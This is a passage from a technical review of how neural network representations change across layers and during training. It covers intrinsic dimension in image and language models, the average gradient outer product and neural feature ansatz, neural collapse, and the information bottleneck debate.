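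Even with random weights, the convolutional layers in their networks tended to raise the short-distance dimension and the fully connected layers tended to lower it, so part of the pattern came from the architecture. Training then raised this dimension slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the final ones. Training changed the long-distance dimension in the same way in the clothing network but raised it in every layer of the ResNet, so training does not lower the dimension of late layers at every scale. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the untrained ResNet mainly extracts local features, which become visible over long distances only after training.

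### How much depends on the images?

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, tested whether the pattern holds for medical images. They trained three VGG and three ResNet designs on two-class tasks from 11 datasets, with up to 1,750 training images per task. The table gives the highest dimension, averaged over the six designs, and how far through the network it occurred.

| Images | Peak dimension | Relative depth of peak |
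|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39 | 65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 77% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14 | 47% |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 40% |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 23% |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 5% |
| Brain CT | 17 | 33% |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 40% |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 40% |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 65% |

On average, dimension peaked 57 percent of the way through the network for the four non-medical datasets and 35 percent of the way through for the seven medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski infer that diagnosis usually requires less abstract features, which a network can prepare in fewer layers. But the two groups overlap. Dimension peaks at the same depth for ImageNet as for three of the medical datasets, and it peaks later for knee X-rays than for ImageNet. The study also did not measure how abstract the features were. Konz and Mazurowski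 propose a more direct test: train networks on increasingly general categories and see whether the peak moves deeper.

Across the 11 datasets, the height of the peak was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. A higher peak may therefore mean only that the images vary in more ways.

The peak of 39 for ImageNet is also far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues reported. The two studies used different estimators, and one measured single categories while the other mixed two. The shape of a curve within one study is therefore more informative than how its height compares with a curve from another study.

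### The high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng and colleagues studied five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096. They drew samples of 10,000 20-word sequences from three text collections and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the last token's representations. The estimates were on the order of ten at every layer, far below the width.

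However, the dimension varied across layers. In four of the models, it began to rise markedly at about layer 6 or 7, and the high phase was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, this phase came later, from about layer 17 to 23. All the models also had a second peak near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

Two controls link the main peak to learned knowledge of language. Untrained models had no peak, and as Pythia trained, the dimension increased at all layers and the peak became more pronounced. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low throughout the trained models.

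Unlike this control, shuffling the labels raised the dimension in the MNIST network. That network had to learn an arbitrary answer for each training image, so it needed to keep the images apart. The language models had already finished training, and the shuffled text contained few of the relationships between words that they had learned to represent.

To find out what the layers encode, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on five tasks. In two, the probe had to identify a surface feature of a sentence, either its length or which of 1,000 words it contained. In the other three, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the order of two clauses had been reversed, or a noun or verb had been replaced with an unsuitable one.

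| Information | Up to the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Becomes harder to read | Remains hard to read |
| Which words occur | Becomes much harder to read | Becomes somewhat easier again |
| Grammar and meaning | Accuracy reaches its best level, or close to it | Accuracy stays high |

Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also approached their best accuracy during the peak in dimension. They improved while the dimension rose, which contradicts the idea that abstraction requires a falling dimension. They stayed just as accurate in later layers, where the dimension was lower, so a high dimension is not necessary for keeping abstract information.

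Cheng and colleagues also found that a text's neighbours changed between layers. They used information imbalance, which measures whether neighbours in one representation are also neighbours in another. Closeness at the peak was a poor guide to closeness in the first layer, but the peak layers of different models predicted one another's neighbours well. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the neighbours in other models better than those models predicted theirs. This would be expected if Pythia and OPT encoded most of the same relationships as the other models, plus some additional ones.

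The peak was also related to how well the models predict text. Cheng and colleagues measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, which is lower for better predictions. Surprisal tended to be lower when the peak was higher (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09) and when it came in an earlier layer (0.65, p = 0.01). Only the second result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Both rest on 15 combinations of five models and three text collections. These observations are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that analyses the text earlier has more layers left to refine its prediction.

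### Do other studies of language models disagree?

Cheng and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 2023 study by Valeriani and colleagues, who mainly examined transformers for images and proteins and added a preliminary analysis of one language model. Valeriani and colleagues also found an early peak in dimension, followed by a valley and sometimes a second peak, but they located the important semantic information in the valley.

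At least part of this disagreement may come from how the two groups tested for meaning. Cheng and colleagues trained probes, whereas Valeriani and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the inputs closest to it. The two tests can give different results for the same layer.

Suppose that one coordinate of a layer is 1 for sentences about sport and −1 for all others, and that 50 irrelevant coordinates vary independently, each with variance 1. A linear probe can identify the topic perfectly from the first coordinate. But the irrelevant coordinates add about 100 to the squared distance between two sentences on average, while a difference in topic adds only 4, so the nearest neighbour of a sentence about sport will often be about something else. If a later layer drops 48 of the irrelevant coordinates, the nearest neighbour in a sample of a few thousand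 sentences will almost always share the topic. In such a network, the linear probe would reach its best accuracy while the dimension is still high, but a nearest-neighbour classifier would do so only after the dimension has fallen.

Both groups could then be right about their own measure of semantic content. Valeriani and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector. Neither group appears to have varied these choices one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributes to their different findings.

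*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In the models studied, the estimated dimension falls in the middle layers, at about the depth where the representation becomes less dependent on particular words. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and they report the same qualitative pattern in four others, including Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama 3 model in which Cheng and colleagues found a peak. A difference between model families is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

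Zhang and colleagues tested abstraction with patterns of repeated words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA but have no words in common. Each sequence contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe on sequences from one vocabulary to identify which of six rules each sequence followed, then tested it on sequences from a second vocabulary. This measures abstraction in the third sense described earlier, transfer to a new context. The probe was most accurate on what the middle layers add to the residual stream. Another probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse at those depths.

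This is good evidence that the middle layers contribute information about abstract rules. Zhang and colleagues also used CKA to compare how the two vocabularies' representations were arranged, and found greater agreement in the middle layers. That result is less clear because the CKA test mixed rules of three and four symbols, such as ABA and ABAB, so some of the agreement may reflect sequence length. The probe did not have this problem because all of its rules had four symbols.

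The link between these results and dimension is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues estimated dimension from the models' answers to 50 school mathematics problems, using at most 30 tokens per answer, rather than from the rule sequences. The fall in dimension and the gain in abstraction therefore occur at similar depths, but on different inputs.

The sampling may also have affected the estimate, which used each vector's 20 nearest neighbours. In a full-length sample, each vector has 29 others from the same answer. In a layer that mainly represents which problem the model is solving, all 20 neighbours could therefore come from that answer. The estimate would then measure variation over the course of a single answer instead of variation between problems. Osman and colleagues found a similar shift when many of their passages ended in the same word, as described in the previous section. Mathematics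 answers are also much less varied than the text collections used by Cheng and colleagues, and may need fewer coordinates for that reason alone.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured dimension in six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He used vectors from every token position in Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer. In all six models, the dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. So a peak can appear even when several tokens come from the same passage. This makes the type of text a more likely explanation for Zhang and colleagues' result, though the models and estimators also differed.

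| Study | Text | Vectors | Estimator | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Three broad text collections | Last token of each sequence | GRIDE, usually from about the 32nd neighbour | Peak, usually from about layer 7 to 20 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | One dataset for one language model | Average over all tokens | TwoNN | Early peak, then a valley |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated mathematics answers | Up to 30 tokens per answer | 20 nearest neighbours | Fall in the middle layers |
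| Mabrok | Wikipedia passages | Every token | TwoNN and a related method | Peak in the middle layers |

Applying each procedure to the same model and texts could settle most of this. For now, the peak in dimension has more support for varied text, and it is uncertain whether it also appears when a model works on a narrow kind of problem.

The TwoNN peaks in Mabrok's six models were similar, between 19.2 and 22.1, although residual stream width ranged from 768 to 2,048. Mabrok treats this similarity as a consistent property of the architecture, but TwoNN begins to underestimate dimension at about this level, which could make different peaks look alike. His second estimator gave peaks of 23.1 to 27.0 for the three small models and 27.0 to 29.8 for the three larger ones. Cheng and colleagues also found higher peaks in larger Pythia models, although the increase was not proportional to width.

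### Language models and the brain

Brain recordings offer another way to test which layers hold abstract information. Researchers play a story to people, record their brain activity, and give a language model the same words. They fit a linear map from a layer's activations to the recordings and test how well it predicts people's brain responses to new material. Intermediate layers usually predict best.

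*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) relates this result to intrinsic dimension. It uses functional MRI scans of three people, who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard one 30-minute podcast. For six OPT and Pythia models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the network, but next-token predictions kept improving up to the last layer.

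In five of the six language models, the GRIDE estimate correlated across layers with how well each layer predicted MRI signals, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.94. In the smallest Pythia model, the correlation was 0.33 and not statistically significant. For the electrode recordings, all six correlations were between 0.82 and 0.97. Results for speech models were mixed. One small model had correlations of −0.14 for MRI and 0.21 for the electrodes, while a larger one, Whisper, had 0.97 and 0.64.

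In a statistical model that included both a layer's dimension and its success at predicting the next token, dimension appeared to be the better explanation. For the MRI data, next-token prediction had no detectable effect after accounting for dimension. For the electrode data, both had an effect, but that of dimension was about four times as large.

These results weaken the theory that language models resemble the brain mainly because both predict upcoming words. They are less informative about dimension. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a model's layers are not independent observations, and any quantity that is low at both ends of a network and high in the middle would correlate with how well each layer predicts brain activity. Semantic information and dimension both tend to follow this pattern. The researchers treat intrinsic dimension as an indicator of learned linguistic structure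 and do not claim that it causes the good predictions.

### Does dimension cause anything?

The evidence so far favours the view that dimension accompanies abstraction without causing it. One theoretical argument for this view is that a layer's estimated dimension can change drastically while the network's behaviour stays the same. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as in the previous section, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But if the neuron is active for every input and the scaling factor is very large, its activation dominates the distances between representations, and the TwoNN estimate falls towards 1.

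Training does not normally produce such extreme weights, so the estimate can still be a useful sign of what a trained layer does. But the dimension can rise alongside different changes, and the estimate alone does not show which one occurred. In the brightness experiment, it rose when the network removed an irrelevant property. With shuffled labels, it rose because the network had to memorise individual images. In language models, it rises where probes find more information about grammar and meaning.

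In the brain study, fine-tuning models to predict brain responses increased both the intrinsic dimension and the semantic content of their representations. Training for brain prediction can therefore cause both changes, but the higher dimension may not have produced the semantic content. The training could have increased the semantic content first, which then raised the dimension, or it could have affected each separately.

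Zhang and colleagues ranked attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention step, by how strongly each seemed to combine information with the others, then tested the effect of removing them. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on mathematics problems fell more when they removed high-scoring heads first than when they removed heads at random, and it fell least when they removed low-scoring heads first. This supports the view that high-scoring heads are important for reasoning. But removing a head changes the information available to later layers as well as the geometry, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to a change in dimension.

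Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that limit the dimension of particular layers while a model processes language. Such a limit would also remove information, so a fair test would need to compare several ways of reaching the same dimension. One version could discard coordinates that probes use to detect grammar, and another could discard coordinates that no known task uses. If both performed equally badly, dimension itself would matter, but if only the first performed badly, the important factor would be which information the layer had lost.

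## Why does training settle on a few directions, and what does it discard?

Each neuron starts with random weights, so it responds to an arbitrary direction in its input. Training often makes the first layer respond mainly to the few directions that affect the answer, as it did with x1 − 2x2 in Xu and Yu's experiments. But a network can fit its training data without this shift, and in some networks the hidden neurons' weights barely change.

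### Lazy training and feature learning

If the weights w stay close to their starting values w0, the output changes almost linearly with them:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w0) + (w − w0) · φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. Training only sets how much each entry of φ(x) counts, while the entries are fixed features that depend on the random initial weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this lazy training and traces it to the scale of the model. If small changes in the weights have a large effect on the output, the network can fit the data before its features change much.

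A single hidden neuron without a nonlinearity is enough to show the effect. It starts with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight a = 1, and the network multiplies any change in its contribution by a fixed factor α:

output = α(a(w1x1 + w2x2) − x1)

The output is zero at first. To compute x1 − x2, training has to bring a(w1, w2) to (1, 0) + (1, −1)/α.

- With α = 100, this is (1.01, −0.01), so the neuron turns by only 0.6 degrees.
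- With α = 0.1, it is (11, −10), so the neuron turns by 42 degrees. The direction (1, −1) is 45 degrees from the start.

Both networks give the correct output for every input, but only the second has a hidden neuron that comes close to representing the difference. The hidden neuron in the first still represents x1 almost exactly.

Researchers call the second case feature learning, and it usually works better. In the experiments of *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, lazy networks did no better than some classical linear methods. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) compared how fast the error on new data falls as the number p of training examples grows. In one comparison, it fell roughly as p^(−1/3) for lazy training and as p^(−1/2) for feature learning. At those rates, 64 times as much data divides the error by 4 for lazy training and by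 8 for feature learning. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that feature learning favours easy examples early in training much more strongly than lazy training does.

### The average gradient outer product

To say which directions a trained network uses, one can measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. For an input x, let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input number, while the weights stay fixed. The outer product ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th derivatives. Averaging these tables over the data gives the average gradient outer product:

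M = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared rate at which the output changes along v. The output is therefore most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

If the output depends only on the difference between two inputs, f(x) = g(x1 − x2), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = g′(x1 − x2) × (1, −1)

Every gradient points along the same line, whatever g is. Its outer product with itself is g′(x1 − x2)² times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If c is the average of g′(x1 − x2)², M has rows (c, −c) and (−c, c). It has rank one, with eigenvalue 2c for (1, −1) and zero for (1, 1). PCA on the greenhouse readings ranked x1 + x2 first, but M leaves it out because the output does not depend on it.

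Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2024, proposed that training makes the weights match M. They compare M with WᵀW, where W holds the first layer's weights. Since vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, it measures how strongly the layer responds to direction v. Their conjecture, the neural feature ansatz, is that

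WᵀW ∝ M^s

for some power s, and likewise for later layers, with M calculated from the derivatives with respect to that layer's input. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution.) A layer should thus respond most to the directions that most affect the output.

Part of the match follows from the chain rule, which makes ∇f a weighted sum of the rows of W, so M cannot contain a direction that the first layer does not respond to. But the first layer can respond strongly to directions that later layers cancel. For example, a wide layer of random weights responds about equally to every direction, even if M has rank one. The conjecture goes beyond the chain rule because it implies that training weakens responses that do not affect the network's output.

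### How well do the weights match?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between WᵀW and M was above 0.85, and it was consistently higher than the correlation between WᵀW before and after training. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, and both choices favoured a close match. For four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998.

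They also compared two networks trained to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen at random weights. Both fitted the training photographs equally well. The network with the trainable first layer learned to weight the pixels around the glasses more heavily, and it made far fewer errors on new photographs.

The matrix can also show that a network relies on the wrong features. One network detected lipstick with 90.8 percent accuracy, but M gave most weight to the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in all test photographs with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. The network probably relied on the eyes because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

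One can calculate M for any function with derivatives, so it can be used without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied it to a kernel machine, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. They fitted the machine, calculated M, used M to reweight the inputs in the similarity formula, and repeated these steps. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was 85.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the same kind of kernel without reweighting. So M contains useful information about features, but this does not show that neural networks learn them in the same way. Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to attend to.

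### Why would training produce the match?

The function x1 − x2 has more than one exact representation with ReLU neurons:

ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2)

Both networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same M, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But WᵀW has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2) for the first network and (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the second. Only the first is a multiple of M. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly and still violate the ansatz, so if trained networks satisfy it, something about training must favour it.

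*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training finds the first kind of solution in a simple setting. The network has one hidden layer, and the target is a single weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many exact solutions in which some neurons point in neither the target direction nor its opposite. But if the starting weights are small enough, training on one example at a time turns every neuron close to one of those two directions.

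This happens because the network's output is close to zero at first, so the error is almost entirely due to the target. On average, the error pushes every neuron's incoming weights along the target direction, or against it if the outgoing weight is negative, whatever direction the neuron points in. The push is proportional to the outgoing weight, which grows in proportion to the part of the incoming weights that already lies along the target. The outgoing weight and this part reinforce each other and grow exponentially, while the part at right angles to the target receives almost no push. If a neuron starts at 45 degrees to the target and the part along it grows by 1 percent per step, that part is about 145 times larger after 500 steps, and the angle is down to 0.4 degrees. The network's weights become large enough to fit the data only after this alignment, and Tsikouras and colleagues prove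 that the later growth does not undo it. If the starting weights were large, the network could fit the data before its neurons had turned, as in lazy training.

Ordinary linear regression could fit the target in this proof, so the proof gives little information about how much of the effect remains in harder tasks. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) proves a related kind of alignment early in training in specific high-dimensional settings.

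Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, is another reason to expect few directions. If we multiply the length of each neuron's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight and add up the results, the total is 2√2, or about 2.8, for the first network above and 4 for the second. Tsikouras and colleagues show that aligned solutions always have the smallest total, so weight decay should favour them too.

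Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the fact that the push from the data and the pull of weight decay must balance when training has converged. Let h be a layer's input for one example, e the derivative of the error with respect to the layer's weighted sums, and λ the strength of weight decay. The balance is

λW = −average of e hᵀ

Multiplying both sides by a direction v gives

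λWv = −average of e (h · v)

If the part of the input along v has no systematic relationship with the error signal e, the right side is zero, and so is Wv, which means the layer has stopped responding to that direction. Weight decay kept shrinking the response, and nothing in the data restored it.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive their own formula for WᵀW from this balance. It has no adjustable exponent, and in five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it generally matched the final weights better than M did. It matched poorly for most of training, so it describes the final weights but not how they develop.

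The right power s in the original conjecture depends on depth, at least in networks without nonlinearities. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved that s is 1/L for L layers if the layers start out balanced, meaning that each stretches the data by the same amount. If three layers each double a vector's length along some direction, together they multiply it by 8. For that direction, M then has the eigenvalue 8² = 64, and WᵀW has the eigenvalue 2² = 4, which is 64^(1/3). If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay balances them during training.

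### Where the match fails

In nonlinear networks, the ansatz can fail even when the network fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues use the target ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), which a hidden layer of two neurons can represent in only one way, apart from rescaling. WᵀW has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it weights all input directions equally. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the gradient is equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and M has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½). Its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼. Raising them to a positive power never makes them equal, so no positive power of M is proportional to WᵀW. Yet the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89, high enough to count as support for the ansatz in many experiments.

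Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a far worse case. The target is 0.02x1x2 + x3x4, and all but one in 100,000 examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point, the output changes only with x1 and x2, so M contains almost nothing else. The network still has to learn the much larger term x3x4 from the rare examples, and most of its weight goes to x3 and x4. The cosine similarity between M and WᵀW was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the formula they derived. Real data are rarely so extreme, but because M averages over the data, a direction that matters greatly in rare cases can almost vanish from it.

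Under less artificial conditions, M and WᵀW tend to agree more closely on directions than on proportions. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) measured how much of each matrix lay within the directions relevant to the task. In long training runs of ReLU networks, the share was 83 to 90 percent for M but 29 to 50 percent for WᵀW. The output had become sensitive mainly to these directions, while at least half of the squared weights lay outside them. The two matrices were therefore not proportional in these networks, though other powers of M might fit WᵀW better.

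*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) therefore tests a weaker claim, that M and WᵀW share eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. Nyström also measures related kinds of misalignment inside the network. In some experiments, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 1,000 while one of these measures did not fall at all. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale, and that lowering the error does not guarantee alignment.

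Even an inaccurate predictor can reveal the relevant directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, studied a kernel machine with fixed features, where each input is either 1 or −1. If there are 1,000 inputs and the target depends on one weighted sum of them, through both a linear and a cubic term, accurate prediction needs on the order of 1,000³, or a billion, examples. But the linear term reveals the direction, and by the theorem, M can recover it from on the order of 1,000^1.5, or about 32,000, examples (both figures leave out constant factors). One could then keep only that weighted sum and learn the cubic term with far less data.

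### Sensitive directions in a language model

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply the same idea to two Pythia models during pretraining. They calculate M from the derivatives of the next-token error with respect to the residual stream, and use linear probes to locate 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity. They then measure what share of the total sensitivity lies in each probe's directions. Sixteen random directions out of 2,048 would hold 1/128 of it on average, so a concept whose 16 directions hold 1/32 has four times the expected share. To control for memorised words, they compare the result with that of a probe trained on random labels.

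This measure first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. It later declined for most of the classification tasks while the probes remained accurate, so the loss can become less sensitive to a concept's directions without the concept becoming harder to read. The early peaks suggest that sensitivity helps to build the concept, but Wang and colleagues cannot establish this because they did not change the sensitivity and observe the result.

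### Neural collapse

The geometry of an image classifier's activations can be very simple by the end of training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes networks that were trained well after they had stopped making errors on the training data. In the last hidden layer, the activation vectors of each class gathered ever more closely around their average, the class mean. The class means spread out evenly, with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the output weights lined up with them. The paper calls this neural collapse.

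The number of dimensions and the angles follow from the number of classes, K. Subtract the overall average from the class means and rescale them to length 1. They now add up to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. If every pair has the same dot product c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

For two classes, the means point in opposite directions. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form the regular tetrahedron of the berry example. With ten classes, c is −1/9, an angle of 96.4 degrees, and the means span nine dimensions. A last hidden layer of 512 neurons would use nine directions, and training images would not differ along the other 503. If the classes are equally common, the participation ratio is exactly 9. The intrinsic dimension would be zero, since complete collapse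 leaves only ten points.

Real networks approach this state without reaching it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. A plausible reason for the even spacing is that the usual classification loss keeps falling as the scores for the right and wrong classes move apart, even when every answer is already correct. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so the means have to gain distance by spreading out.

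Some researchers suspect that neural collapse and the match between weights and gradients have a common cause. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) proposes M as the link. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) suggest six relations by which weights, activations and gradients align with one another. In their theory, the outcome depends on the balance between regularisation, such as weight decay, and gradient noise.

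Collapse on the training data does not guarantee good results on other data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that test images did not collapse in the same way in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance, both on test images and after transfer to a new task. Transfer can suffer because a fully collapsed network that sorts cats from dogs gives every training dog the same vector in its last hidden layer, which removes any information about breed. A new task that uses the same classes does not have this problem. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) finds a similar pattern with a related measure, the alignment between a representation and the labels. Higher alignment went with better transfer to similar tasks and worse transfer to dissimilar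 ones.

A standard language model cannot collapse in this exact form. Its classes are the possible next tokens, and 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, more than the residual stream usually has. The training error also never reaches zero, because the same words can continue in different ways. The representations of contexts with similar continuations could still move closer together, which is a much weaker property than collapse.

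### Do networks fit first and compress later?

Neural collapse concerns distances between activation vectors. The information bottleneck theory uses mutual information to make a more general claim about what a layer discards. The mutual information I(X;T) between an input X and a layer's activations T is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a good layer keeps I(X;T) small while retaining as much information as possible about the correct output.

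In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. In the first, the layers gain information about both the input and the output. In the second, which is much longer, they lose information about the input. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises the theory that networks work on new data because this compression removes noise and irrelevant detail.

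The weakness turned out to be in the measurement. Activations are continuous numbers, so researchers usually divide their range into bins and treat two activations in the same bin as equal, which makes the result depend on which bins the activations fall into.

Consider one neuron with weight w and four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, which amount to 2 bits of information. Let the bins be 0.5 wide, starting at zero in both directions. As the weight grows during training, the measured information changes as follows:

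| Weight | Bits measured with tanh | Bits measured with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Actual information, at any of these weights | 2 | 1.5 |

With tanh, the measurement rises and then falls, as in the two phases, even though the neuron always gives four different outputs and so loses no information. It falls because tanh flattens out. At w = 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0.995 and 0.99999, which fall in the same bin. The ReLU neuron does lose information, since −2 and −1 both give zero, but the measurement only rises.

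In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported this kind of difference in full networks, which had a compression phase with tanh neurons but not with ReLU or linear ones. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) summarises their conclusion that the phase is caused by the activation function and is not inherent to training. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that worked well on new data without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, though, their networks reduced the information about that part while fitting the data, rather than in a later phase. A layer can therefore discard irrelevant detail even when its total information about the input keeps rising.

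Later studies partly supported both sides. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the problem by using networks whose activations take only a limited set of values, which let them calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. They also confirmed that results can support or contradict the theory depending on how the activations are binned. *Learning in PINNs* (2024), a study of networks that solve physics equations, scaled the bins to the range of each layer's activations. It found some compression, but most of the information needed to tell inputs apart was present in all layers from early in training.

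Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues offered a different interpretation in 2019. They added a little noise to each neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful, and tracked where the activations moved. The information fell when activations for inputs of the same class formed tight clusters, because the noise made the members of a cluster hard to tell apart. On this view, earlier researchers had measured a real change in geometry and described it as a loss of information. Neural collapse is an extreme form of the same clustering.

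### Can a network work well without losing anything?

If discarding information were necessary, a network that keeps all of it should fail. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Arnold Smeulders and Edouard Oyallon tested this in 2018 with an image network called i-RevNet, in which one can recover the input exactly from any layer before the final classification step. Each block splits its activations into two halves, u and v, and outputs

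(v, u + F(v))

where F is an ordinary set of layers. F can merge inputs freely, because the block also passes on v itself. If u = 5, v = 2 and F(2) = 3, the block outputs (2, 8). To reverse it, one reads off v = 2, calculates F(2) = 3 again, and subtracts it from 8. On ImageNet, the network was about as accurate as a comparable ResNet that had no such guarantee. Its hidden layers therefore did not need to lose anything about the image, although the final step, which turns the last layer into class scores, still did.

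Ordinary language models seem to have a similar property without any special design. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer almost surely gives different texts different representations, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same representation.

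The intuition is that two different texts can have exactly the same representation only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which random weights almost never do. In the two-bit network, (0,1) and (1,0) merged because x1 and x2 had exactly equal weights. If the weights were 1 and 1.001, the hidden activations would differ slightly, and one could still tell which bit was on. (This reasoning requires smooth nonlinearities, because a ReLU can merge inputs over a whole range of weights.)

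### Lost or only hard to read

A difference of 0.001 between two activations preserves information in the mathematical sense but may be useless to the rest of the network. Suppose a layer multiplies an irrelevant variable with variance 1 by 0.001 and stores the result. Without noise, a later layer can recover the variable perfectly by multiplying by 1,000. But if rounding or deliberately added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best linear estimate recovers only about 1 percent of the variable's variance. The stored variable will also have little effect on TwoNN and CKA measurements.

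Information can also be hard to read without being faint. The rectangle of four berries contains everything needed to calculate the product of colour and shape. No linear probe can separate the berries by that product, but a probe with one hidden layer could. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost information, and its success shows only that the information is present in an easily readable form.

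Cheng and colleagues found that, in the language models they studied, sentence length became harder to recover from the layers leading up to the peak in dimension. Their probes used the last token's vector. If that vector is different for every text, it still contains the length in principle, and the layers have made the length hard to recover without erasing it.

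## How does a network learn relationships among data?

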